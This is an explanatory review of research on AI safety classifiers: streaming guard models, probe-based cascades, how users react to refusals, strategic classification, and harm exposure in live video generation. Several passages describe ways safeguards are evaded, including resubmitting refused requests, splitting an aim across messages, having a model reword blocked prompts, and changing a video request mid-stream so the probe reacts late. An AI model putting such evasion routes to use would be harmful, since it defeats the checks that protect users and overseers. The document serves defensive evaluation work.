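A small model can even do better than a large one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared a model with 300 million parameters with one of 7 billion. The small model had a higher F1 on both WildGuard (0.793 against 0.735) and ToxicChat (0.23 against 0.21). Training data mattered far more than size on ToxicChat, where the small model scored 0.69 after training on a cleaned mixture of data that included ToxicChat's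 training set.

However, small models often do much worse than larger ones on material that differs from standard benchmarks. Flash-Lite missed far more long attacks than the larger Flash in the Gemini tests, and small general-purpose guards raised far more false alarms than their larger versions in the MindGuard tests. An operator who picks a small model for its speed therefore needs to test it on long, unusual and specialist inputs.

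### How can a classifier judge an unfinished reply?

An ordinary guard model can check a reply during generation by rereading everything written so far after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token reply, this means reading 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the length of the reply. Streaming classifiers avoid most of this work by keeping their internal states and processing each new token only once.

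Training a streaming classifier is harder than running one, because people usually label whole replies. If a developer labels every partial version of a harmful reply as harmful, the classifier learns to treat opening words such as "The" or "I" as signs of harm. To avoid this, the developer needs separate labels for the partial replies.

The Qwen team created such labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of its guard model:

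1. Take a reply labelled "unsafe" or "controversial" and cut it off after each token.
2. Have several language models continue each beginning, and have the ordinary Qwen3Guard judge the completed replies.
3. If at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, ask a larger model whether the beginning is already unsafe on its own.
4. Find the first token that meets both conditions. Label everything before it "safe", and give that token and all later ones the label of the whole reply.

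The third step is necessary because language models sometimes continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies every token but treats a reply as unsafe only after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe. This rule filters out isolated errors but delays the decision by one token.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a classifier developed at SB Intuitions that predicts harm in the text still to come. A classifier that looks for the point where text becomes unsafe may still label a beginning such as "To build a bomb, first you must" as safe. StreamGuard is meant to give it a high harm score because the likely continuations are harmful.

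To produce its training targets, four language models each write four continuations of a beginning. The ordinary Qwen3Guard gives each completed reply a harm score $s_m$ between 0 and 1, and the target is the average:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} s_m$$

If four of the 16 completed replies score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.25. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the text so far, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when in use. It flags a reply after two consecutive predictions above 0.5.

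### How well do streaming classifiers work?

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two streaming classifiers on the same tests. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters, and for the Qwen models, "controversial" counts as harmful.

| | Ordinary Qwen3Guard, full replies | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six response benchmarks | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.819 |
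| Harmful replies flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | not tested | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged later | not tested | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | not tested | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on harmless XSTest replies | not tested | 4.6% | 4.5% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 score is about three points lower when it classifies replies as they appear than when it classifies complete replies. StreamGuard makes up about half of that loss and misses fewer harmful replies. The difference in false alarms between the two is smaller than the variation between StreamGuard's training runs.

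A classifier can stop harm earlier if it accepts more false alarms. When trained on the highest of the 16 harm scores instead of the average, StreamGuard flagged 95.1% of harmful replies in time, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8% and F1 on the response benchmarks fell to 0.790. Training on the lowest score cut false alarms to 4.1%, but StreamGuard then flagged only 82.5% of harmful replies in time.

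The timing results come from 813 stored replies, and the test is easier than real use in several ways. All the replies are harmful, so a classifier that immediately flagged every reply would get a perfect score. In 91% of them, the harm starts in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful later. A flag counts as "in time" if it comes by the end of the harmful sentence, when a user could already have read the whole sentence. The test also replays existing text, whereas a live system has to do something after it stops a reply, and the user may respond.

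Replies that include a model's reasoning are harder to judge because they are long and unstructured. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such replies.

StreamGuard may also have trouble with harmless prompts that lead to harmful replies. The researchers sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe replies in their training data came from such prompts. The classifier may therefore have learned to classify any reply to a harmless-looking prompt as safe.

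Compute time is a smaller problem. The streaming classifiers averaged between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the models they protected needed to write one token. But the slowest classifier took 97% as long as Llama 3 8B needed per token, so even a short queue would make it fall behind.

A product can also reduce exposure by holding back some text and replacing it if necessary. The Qwen team tested this with CARE, a method that discards text after a flag and steers the model towards a safer answer. With a 40-token buffer and up to five retries, it raised a small model's share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average wait was about 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would probably wait less.

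### How does Anthropic train a probe on whole conversations?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system uses a streaming probe that scores every token. Anthropic found a way to train the probe with one label for each request and its reply, without labelling each partial exchange.

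Two exchanges can begin identically even if only one later turns harmful. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to assign a 50% chance of harm to their shared, harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with two changes.

The first is smoothing. If $z_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$, training uses the average of the last 16 scores:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

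Averaging keeps a single stray score from triggering the probe, but slightly delays the stop. Suppose a score above 0 means "harmful". If the text turns harmful and the scores jump from −2 to 4, the average takes six tokens to rise above 0. In use, the system instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The second change is a weighted loss. The loss measures the probe's error during training, and each token's error counts in proportion to

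$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

In a harmful exchange, for example, the smoothed score might be −4 for the first 80 tokens and 4 for the last 20. These weights give the harmless beginning only 0.13% of the total, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring it as harmless. Equal weights would give it 80%, and training would push its scores up. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets most of the weight and a large penalty. That penalty suits streaming, where a single false flag blocks the rest of the reply.

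The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards. Each change lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both lowered it most. The best probe, which reads every layer of the protected model, let about 1.4% of attacks through, almost matching a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so it does not show how much harmful text a user would have seen before the flag.

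### What does a cascade save?

A cascade checks everything with a cheap classifier and sends only doubtful cases to a more expensive one. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per item, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of items, the average cost is:

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In an earlier Anthropic cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total cost of $0.33c_2 + 0.10c_2 = 0.43c_2$, less than half that of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so making it cheaper would save much more than escalating fewer cases.

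Anthropic's current design therefore uses the probe as its first stage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

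Anthropic tried this system in a shadow deployment in December 2025, running it on live traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system used about one fortieth of the computation of an earlier single classifier that read everything. The cascade explains only part of this reduction. With a first stage that uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the formula gives an 18-fold reduction compared with running the second classifier on everything. The reported reduction is larger because the earlier classifier used about three times as much computation as its newer replacement.

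The system that uses less compute showed no clear loss of accuracy. People hired to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. Three weaknesses are too few to show which system is safer.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts the probe's verdict if the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends requests with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their tests on cyberattack requests, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost.

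Adding a classifier that uses little compute to one that uses more can improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing a classifier with a probe may therefore improve accuracy more than pairing it with another language model.

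Google's evidence for better accuracy is weaker than its evidence for lower cost. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data. They also report good results from sending 8% of requests to Gemini. By the formula, that would cost about one twelfth as much as sending every request to Gemini, so the 8% figure and the fiftyfold saving probably come from different threshold settings.

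### What can go wrong in a cascade?

In a system like Anthropic's, the second classifier checks only the requests that the first one flags, so it can't catch harmful requests that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful requests and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 90%. Google's second stage likewise can't catch harmful requests that score below the lower threshold, and the probe flags high-scoring requests without a second check.

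Developers therefore set the first threshold low, which sends many harmless messages to the second stage. They can also give the first stage an easier task. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a first stage that checks only whether a conversation is about biology. A topic is harder to miss than a disguised attack, but the system then has to examine every harmless biology conversation more closely, including students' homework questions.

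The share of messages escalated, $e$, also depends on the traffic. Because harm is rare, almost all escalated messages are harmless, so $e$ is close to the first stage's false positive rate. That rate can change sharply with new data. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the MTK detector flagged two to five times as many harmless ToxicChat prompts as intended. As the first stage of a cascade, it would have increased the second stage's computation by the same factor.

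Delays could grow even faster than costs. If the servers for the second classifier are busy 60% of the time when 5.5% of traffic reaches them, they would be busy all the time at 9.2%, and the queue would keep growing. A popular news story about a disease outbreak might be enough to raise the share that much.

The average delay doesn't show how unevenly users wait. If the system escalates 5.5% of exchanges to a second check that takes 0.3 seconds, and holds back the reply during that time, the average delay is only 0.017 seconds. But one reply in 18 is delayed by the full 0.3 seconds, and people who work on sensitive subjects would wait far more often than others.

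An operator can look for missed harm by sending the second classifier a random sample of the messages that the first classifier did not escalate. The sample must be large when harm is rare. If 100 of a million messages are harmful and the first classifier misses 10 of them, a 1% sample would contain an average of only 0.1 missed messages.

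## How do users change what a classifier has to judge?

When a chatbot refuses a request, some people send it again. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They studied 275,635 requests for stories, 43.5% of them explicit, and linked each request to earlier ones with similar wording, including those in separate conversations. The chatbot refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the non-explicit ones.

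After a sensitive request was refused, 17% of the messages that followed repeated the same text within two hours. After one was answered, 8% did, presumably because people wanted another version of the story. The 17% excludes people who stopped writing after a refusal. About 36% of the repeated requests got an answer.

Few jailbreaks in WildChat were reactions to a refusal. When a chain of related requests contained a jailbreak, the first request already included it 83% of the time. WildChat's users may not be typical, because the site offered free access without a personal ChatGPT account, which may have attracted people with disallowed requests. Another limitation is that the refusals came from the chatbot itself, not from a separate safety classifier.

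### Explaining, leaving and giving up

Other users explain what they meant. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how accounts imitate celebrities. A language model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 chatbots. The researchers measured how much of the harmless information each chatbot provided and rated its most harmful reply from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as harmful. The table gives the range across chatbots.

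| | Harmless information provided | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | 11–38% | 1.3–2.8 |
| Purpose stated in the first message | 25–72% | 1.5–2.9 |
| Purpose explained in later messages | 37–75% | 2.1–3.9 |
| Later messages only object, rephrase or acknowledge | 15–50% | 1.7–3.3 |

Explaining helped much more than objecting or rephrasing. Harm ratings rose more with explanations than without them for all 14 chatbots, though Zheng and colleagues describe the loss of safety as minimal. The stated purposes were true by design, but a deployed classifier can't check whether a purpose is true, and someone with a harmful aim can give the same explanation.

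A user can also spread one aim over several messages. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three assistants with a simulated user who adapted each message to the previous reply. Assistants that seemed robust when the whole aim came in one message complied much more often when it was split across several. In live video, a user can change the request while the output is still running.

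Some people leave the chatbot instead. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental-health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Another still felt that nobody could help, and a third later decided that a refusal had been right. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is.

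Many people can easily switch chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey in which 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums, so this share is probably higher than in the general population. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic chatbots, found that users often recommended less restrictive products when they thought a company had tightened its filters.

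A refusal may also make people less open. A clinician in the study by Tang and colleagues said clients sometimes feel betrayed after she reports a suicide risk, and may stop confiding in her. If chatbot users react the same way to a refusal, their later messages will contain fewer of the signs that a crisis classifier detects.

Explaining a refusal may help only if refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. People were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when they were infrequent. These refusals were for lack of knowledge, so people may react differently to safety refusals. If they react similarly, an explanation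 will do little to make refusals acceptable to someone whose ordinary work keeps triggering a classifier.

### How much do repeated attempts help?

Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of catching each harmful attempt, and a user tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the classifier catches all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%, so at least one gets through about 40% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the classifier would have to catch 99.5% of attempts.

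Real attempts are not independent, since a caught attempt can make the next one more or less likely to get through. The classifier catches 95% of first attempts in every row of the table, so a benchmark of single prompts would give it the same recall in every row.

| How the ten attempts are related | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| For 95% of users the classifier catches every attempt, and for 5% it catches none | 5% |
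| It catches 99% of attempts from half of users and 91% from the other half | 35% |
| The user learns, so the miss rate rises by one point per attempt, from 5% to 14% | 63% |

Differences between users lower the figure because some people are unlikely to succeed however often they try. Users also learn something about what the system blocks from each refusal, which raises the figure.

The WildChat results show strong dependence between attempts. The chatbot refused about 64% of resent requests, compared with 23% of explicit requests in general. Among users who tried both, 28% of resends got through in a new conversation, but only 7% in the same one, where the earlier refusal was still in the model's context. These figures can't be applied directly to classifiers, because a chatbot's replies vary randomly, whereas many classifiers always give the same text the same verdict. Resending unchanged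 text to such a classifier would not change the result.

An operator can also treat repeated flags as evidence of misuse. Suppose it suspends an account after three flags, and the classifier has a 95% chance of catching each harmful attempt, independent of the others. The user then has only a 14% chance of getting at least one attempt through before suspension. But a suspended user can open another account, and the same rule would suspend a harmless user whose field the classifier consistently misjudges.

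### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their inputs to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of original inputs, $h(x)$ the correct verdict on input $x$, and $c(x, y)$ the cost of changing $x$ into $y$. A verdict is 1 for "accept" or −1 for "reject".

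1. Jury publishes a classifier $f$.
2. Contestant replaces each input $x$ with $\Delta(x)$, which can be $x$ itself.

Jury tries to maximise its accuracy, judged by the original inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right]$$

Contestant tries to maximise the value of the verdicts minus the cost of the changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))\right]$$

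Going from "reject" to "accept" is worth 2, so Contestant changes an input only if the change costs less than 2.

Suppose a forum regards posts with three or more advertising links as spam, and posters think getting a post accepted is worth the effort of removing one link but not two. If the forum accepts up to two links, a spammer with three links removes one and gets in. If it accepts at most one, the spammer would have to remove two and doesn't bother, while an honest poster with two links can still get in by removing one. When posters know the stricter rule, it gives the right result for every post as originally written. But it makes honest posters with two links do extra work, and it wrongly refuses those who don't know the rule.

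Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers there can't freely change their messages to avoid detection, since a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little.

The model assumes that people know the classifier and respond perfectly. AI companies rarely publish their classifiers, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to adapt to a hidden one. Recent evidence cited in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) suggests that real people's changes differ substantially from the perfect response. The theory is therefore better at explaining why accuracy falls than at predicting by how much.

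Measuring accuracy by the original input also works poorly for some chat users. If someone removes the harmful part of a request and tries again, the new request is harmless and the classifier is right to accept it, but this measure would count that as an error.

### Performative prediction

A broader theory allows both the inputs and their correct labels to change. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected loss on a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

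$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here $Z$ is an input with its correct label, and $\ell$ is the model's loss on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace $\mathcal{D}$ with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results when the model with parameters $\theta$ makes the decisions. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

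$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta)$$

Strategic classification is a special case of this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split the performative risk into two parts. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is its proposed replacement, then:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \left[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\right]$$

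The first part is the new model's expected loss on traffic collected while the old one was in use. The second is the change in loss caused by people's reactions to the new model. Suppose a new classifier misjudges 3% of stored traffic, but 5% of traffic after its release because users have adapted. The second part is two percentage points, which a test on stored traffic can't measure. Anthropic's shadow deployment had the same limitation, because users were reacting to the system already in place.

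Developers often respond by retraining on recent traffic. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that is optimal for the traffic it produces, if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have only small effects on the traffic. Large neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so the proof doesn't cover guard models. Even a stable model may not be the best one, because another model might do better on the traffic it would produce.

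How much people change their behaviour seems to depend on what they notice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes a Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, the author became less likely to post similar comments, but only hiding the comment had no significant effect. In the theory's terms, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ changed when people knew about the decision.

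Grüning and Katsaros also ran two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The second reduced views of offensive posts by 95%, but neither trial significantly changed how much offensive content people posted. The trials varied what people saw in their feeds, so they don't show how people react when a platform hides their posts. A chatbot's refusal is more like Facebook's removal notice, because the user will almost certainly see it.

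### What do the logs leave out?

A block often ends the conversation, so the operator's log doesn't show how it would have continued. Suppose a classifier stops 1,000 conversations at the second message, and 100 of them would have become harmful later. The log would look the same if 900 of them would have. Reviewers can judge the messages in the log, but they can't read the explanation a user would have given next or the answer the model would have written.

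Retraining on such logs can reinforce the old classifier's mistakes. If developers treat every blocked conversation as harmful, the new classifier learns to block the same harmless requests. If they leave out blocked conversations, it has no examples of the kinds of requests the old classifier blocked most often. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that data collected under one model usually can't show how another would perform after release.

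When users leave a product, their messages disappear from the data, which can make its classifier look better. Suppose a product gets 10,000 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones a week, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision is about 8.7%. If false refusals drive away half of the harmless users while the harmful ones stay, precision rises to 16%, even though the classifier's recall and false positive rate haven't changed.

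Logs can also split related requests across conversations. When Deshmukh and colleagues could link a request to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. An operator who studies one conversation at a time may therefore count a blocked request and its successful repeat as unrelated cases.

### Can simulated users replace real ones?

Developers can simulate users' reactions before release, but a medical study gives reason for caution. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised study in which people asked language models for medical advice. The models did well on the medical cases when tested alone, but members of the public who used them did not. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* contrasts this failure with the near-perfect results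 of models such as GPT-4o on medical knowledge tests.

According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted these problems.

The study did not test safety classifiers, so it can't show how much their accuracy falls in real use. It is evidence about interactive testing in general, which matters here because much of the research on reactions to refusals relies on simulated users. Zheng and colleagues had annotators check their simulated messages, and a majority rated 82.1% of them as natural. But a natural-sounding message may not be what a real user would have sent at that point, and the researchers chose how often each kind of reaction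 occurred. Their results therefore show how chatbots respond to an explanation or an objection, but not how many people would offer one.

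## How are safety checks tested when video is generated live?

Some video products now show a scene while they are still generating it, so the user can change it along the way. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier tools, where the user enters a prompt, waits and gets a finished clip. For safety, Runway normally scans the prompt, generates the video and scans the result before showing it, according to McDowell's *Moderation in Real Time* (2026). In a live stream, the user sees the video before that second scan can run.

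A classifier could get a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark by flagging every harmful clip once it had finished, but people watching live would already have seen the clips. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore judged safety checks by how much harmful video reaches the viewer. The main generator they used, Self-Forcing, makes a clip in seven chunks and releases each one as soon as it is ready. The first chunk has 9 frames and the others have 12 each, for a total of 81 frames, or about five seconds of video.

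### Exposure

Exposure is the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the safety system stops the stream. Let $h_t$ be the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$, $\nu$ the first harmful chunk, and $\tau$ the chunk that the system blocks. If the system never acts on a stream of $N$ chunks, $\tau = N + 1$. Exposure is then:

$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\tau-1} h_t$$

Suppose a scene turns violent partway through the third chunk:

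| Chunk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Harmful frames | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With no safety system, the viewer sees 56 harmful frames. A system that blocks chunk 3 before it appears has an exposure of 0. One that examines each chunk just after showing it would stop the stream after chunk 3, with an exposure of 8, and one that first reacts at chunk 5 has an exposure of 20. A benchmark that records only whether a system flagged the clip would score all three the same.

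A system could reach zero exposure by blocking everything, so Cao and colleagues also report the share of harmless streams that each system interrupts.

### How did the test work?

The main comparison used 599 streams, 374 from unsafe requests and 225 from harmless ones. The unsafe requests asked for pornography, violence, disturbing imagery or a harmful sequence of actions. About half of them asked for the harmful content from the start, and the rest began with an ordinary scene.

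Labelling every frame by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used five automatic detectors. Four score single frames, and the fifth, a video language model, scores a whole chunk of video. A chunk counted as harmful if any detector's score passed its threshold. They set the thresholds so that the detectors together flagged just under 1% of chunks from harmless streams.

The video language model is also the most accurate safety check in the test, but running it on every chunk takes a lot of computation. Cao and colleagues therefore built a cascade with an activation probe as its first stage:

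1. The generator computes the next chunk in a compressed form.
2. The probe scores the generator's internal states, which takes 1.8 milliseconds.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system turns the chunk into frames and shows them.
4. If the score is above it, the system holds the frames back while the video model examines them, which takes about 0.32 seconds.
5. If the video model judges the chunk harmful, the stream stops. Otherwise the chunk appears and the stream continues.

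A false alarm from the probe causes only a short delay, so its threshold can be low. One way to set the threshold is to run the probe on $n$ harmless streams, record each stream's highest score, and use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. With 99 streams and $\alpha$ = 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If new harmless streams resemble the old ones, at most 5% of them should then trigger a check, on average over possible calibration sets. The rate for a single calibration set can be higher. With 112 calibration streams and a target of 1%, 3.5% of new harmless streams triggered a check, though the video model cleared all the streams it checked.

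### What did each defence let through?

The table shows averages. "Random chunks" means that the video model checked chunks chosen by chance, at about the same cost as the cascade.

| Defence | Harmful frames shown, out of 81 | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Video model, random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 |
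| Image moderator, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Probe alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Probe and video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |
| Video model, every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |

The cascade let through 2.35 harmful frames, compared with 0.91 for the full check, and used about a fifteenth of the computation on harmless streams. Almost all of its advantage over random checks comes from the probe's choice of chunks. The video model also matters, because exposure rose to 8.26 frames when an image detector judged the flagged chunks instead. When the cascade was allowed more computation, about half as much as the full check uses, its exposure fell to 0.91 frames, matching the full check.

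The fifteenfold saving applies only to harmless streams. On unsafe requests, the cascade checked 21.7 frames per stream and the full check 32.6. The gap is smaller there because the full check stops early when it finds harm. Across the whole test, where most requests were unsafe, average checking time fell only from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds per stream. In a product where harm is rare, the saving should be close to fifteenfold, as long as harmless streams trigger the probe no more often than they did in this test.

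The headline figure of 2.35 frames is probably also slightly low by chance. When the researchers retrained the same probe from three other random starting points, exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames. They had fixed the original probe before making this comparison, so they did not pick the best of the four, but a developer who repeats the work should expect a result nearer to 3 or 4, which is still far better than random checks. The image moderator's results are slightly worse than they could have been, because it examined each chunk after the viewer had seen it. Holding chunks back until the moderator had checked them would have cut its exposure at 16 frames a second from 9.36 to 7.27 frames.

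Checking speed also depends on the hardware. In the researchers' timing test, each chunk took about 1.87 seconds to generate but contained only 0.75 seconds of video, so the 0.32-second check added relatively little to the total time. If a product generated video at playback speed, the same check would take over 40% of the 0.75 seconds available for each chunk.

Cao and colleagues also tried to repair harmful streams instead of stopping them. They rolled the generator back and pushed its internal states away from the direction associated with harm. In 88% of attempts the probe's score fell below its threshold, but exposure to harmful content fell only from 46.25 to 40.74 frames. The intervention changed the signal that the probe measures but left most of the harm on screen, so a test that relied on the probe's scores would have counted it as a success.

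### The prompt filter that looked perfect

A simple prompt filter did better on the benchmark than any of these defences. The filter was a language model asked whether each request should be refused. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and none of the 225 harmless ones. The eight unsafe requests it missed produced no labelled harm, so its exposure was zero. On this evidence, an operator using the filter would have no reason to check the video.

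The result depends on how the researchers wrote the requests, because they named the intended harm in every unsafe one. They therefore wrote another 509 requests without naming any harm. Of these, 379 had an unsafe intention. Some described a situation that would be unsafe to show, some combined details that are harmless separately, and some indicated that a scene would change without specifying how. The other 130 were plainly harmless but in risky domains, such as an amateur boxing match or a life drawing class. The researchers generated a stream from every request, including those the filter would have blocked.

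| Requests | Number | Blocked by the filter | Streams with labelled harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe situation, harm not named | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Harmless details, unsafe together | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Unspecified change of scene | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Plainly harmless, risky domain | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Harmless requests from the benchmark | 225 | 0% | 2.7% |

The prompt filter blocked 21.8% of the 509 requests. Its block rate barely varied with intention, at about 22% for requests with an unsafe intention and 21% for plainly harmless ones. A request's wording had little to do with whether its stream contained harm, so this was largely not a flaw in the filter. Harm appeared in about 20% of the streams from requests with an unsafe intention and in 23.8% of those from harmless requests in risky domains, and a prompt filter can stop such harm only by refusing ordinary requests.

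Whether some of this output counts as harmful depends on the operator's policy. A life drawing class usually has a nude model, and an operator may allow one when an adult asks for that scene. The automatic labels, which include a nudity detector, apply the same rule to every request. The 23.8% figure is therefore better evidence that a generator can show sensitive material without an explicit request than of how often it upsets people.

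The cascade's advantage also disappeared on these requests. Average exposure was 7.91 frames with no defence, 3.26 with the cascade and 2.08 with an image moderator that sampled two frames a second. The image moderator checked about twice as many frames as the cascade's budget allowed, but spread its checks evenly over the stream. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single frame can usually show harm that nobody asked for, which suits an image moderator. Their probe had been trained on requests that openly asked for harm. Retraining it on about half of the new set cut exposure on the other half from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, compared with 2.03 for the full check.

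In another test, a language model reworded the 366 requests that the filter had blocked, and got 154 of them accepted within eight attempts. The reworded requests led to less harm than the originals, with an average exposure of 14.93 frames when nothing checked the video. The cascade reduced this to 2.59, close to its result on the main benchmark. The cascade seems to cope well with disguised wording, but less well with kinds of harm missing from its training data.

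### What if the request changes during the stream?

The point of an interactive product is that users can redirect a scene, but most test streams followed one request from start to finish. To test mid-stream changes, the researchers replaced the request at the second or third chunk in 360 streams, and the new request was unsafe in 240 of them.

| Defence | Harmful frames shown after an unsafe change |
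|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| Video model, random chunks | 9.66 |
| Probe and video model | 6.63 |
| Image moderator, 2 frames a second | 4.02 |
| Video model, every chunk | 1.48 |

On the main benchmark, the cascade prevented 95% of the exposure. Here it prevented 39%, while the full check still prevented 86%. The video model could recognise the harm, but the probe often didn't send it the right chunks. The generator keeps a memory of earlier chunks, and after a change that memory still describes the harmless opening, so the internal states scored by the probe change later than the picture does. This is a serious weakness because such changes are what set live products apart.

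An operator can reduce the problem by running the prompt filter on each new instruction. This would catch instructions that name the harm, but not the kinds of request the filter missed earlier.

Retries raise exposure too. Cao and colleagues gave each unsafe request up to four attempts and counted the harmful frames shown across all of them. With the cascade, average exposure rose from 2.53 frames on a single attempt to 8.28. With the full check, it rose from 0.91 to 2.34. The simulated user only resubmitted the same words, so these figures don't account for users who learn from earlier blocks.

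### Do the results hold for longer streams and other generators?

The researchers also generated longer streams of 21 chunks, or 249 frames. Exposure was 134.01 frames with no defence, 116.49 with random checks, 8.78 with the cascade and 2.09 with the full check. They conclude that letting the probe choose which chunks to check is worth about three times as much as in the shorter streams. This is true in number of frames, but the streams are also three times as long. The cascade let through a slightly larger share of the harmful frames, 6.6% compared with 5.1% in the shorter streams. Allowing it more computation lowered its exposure to 3.76 frames, and on harmless streams it still used only 8% as much computation as the full check.

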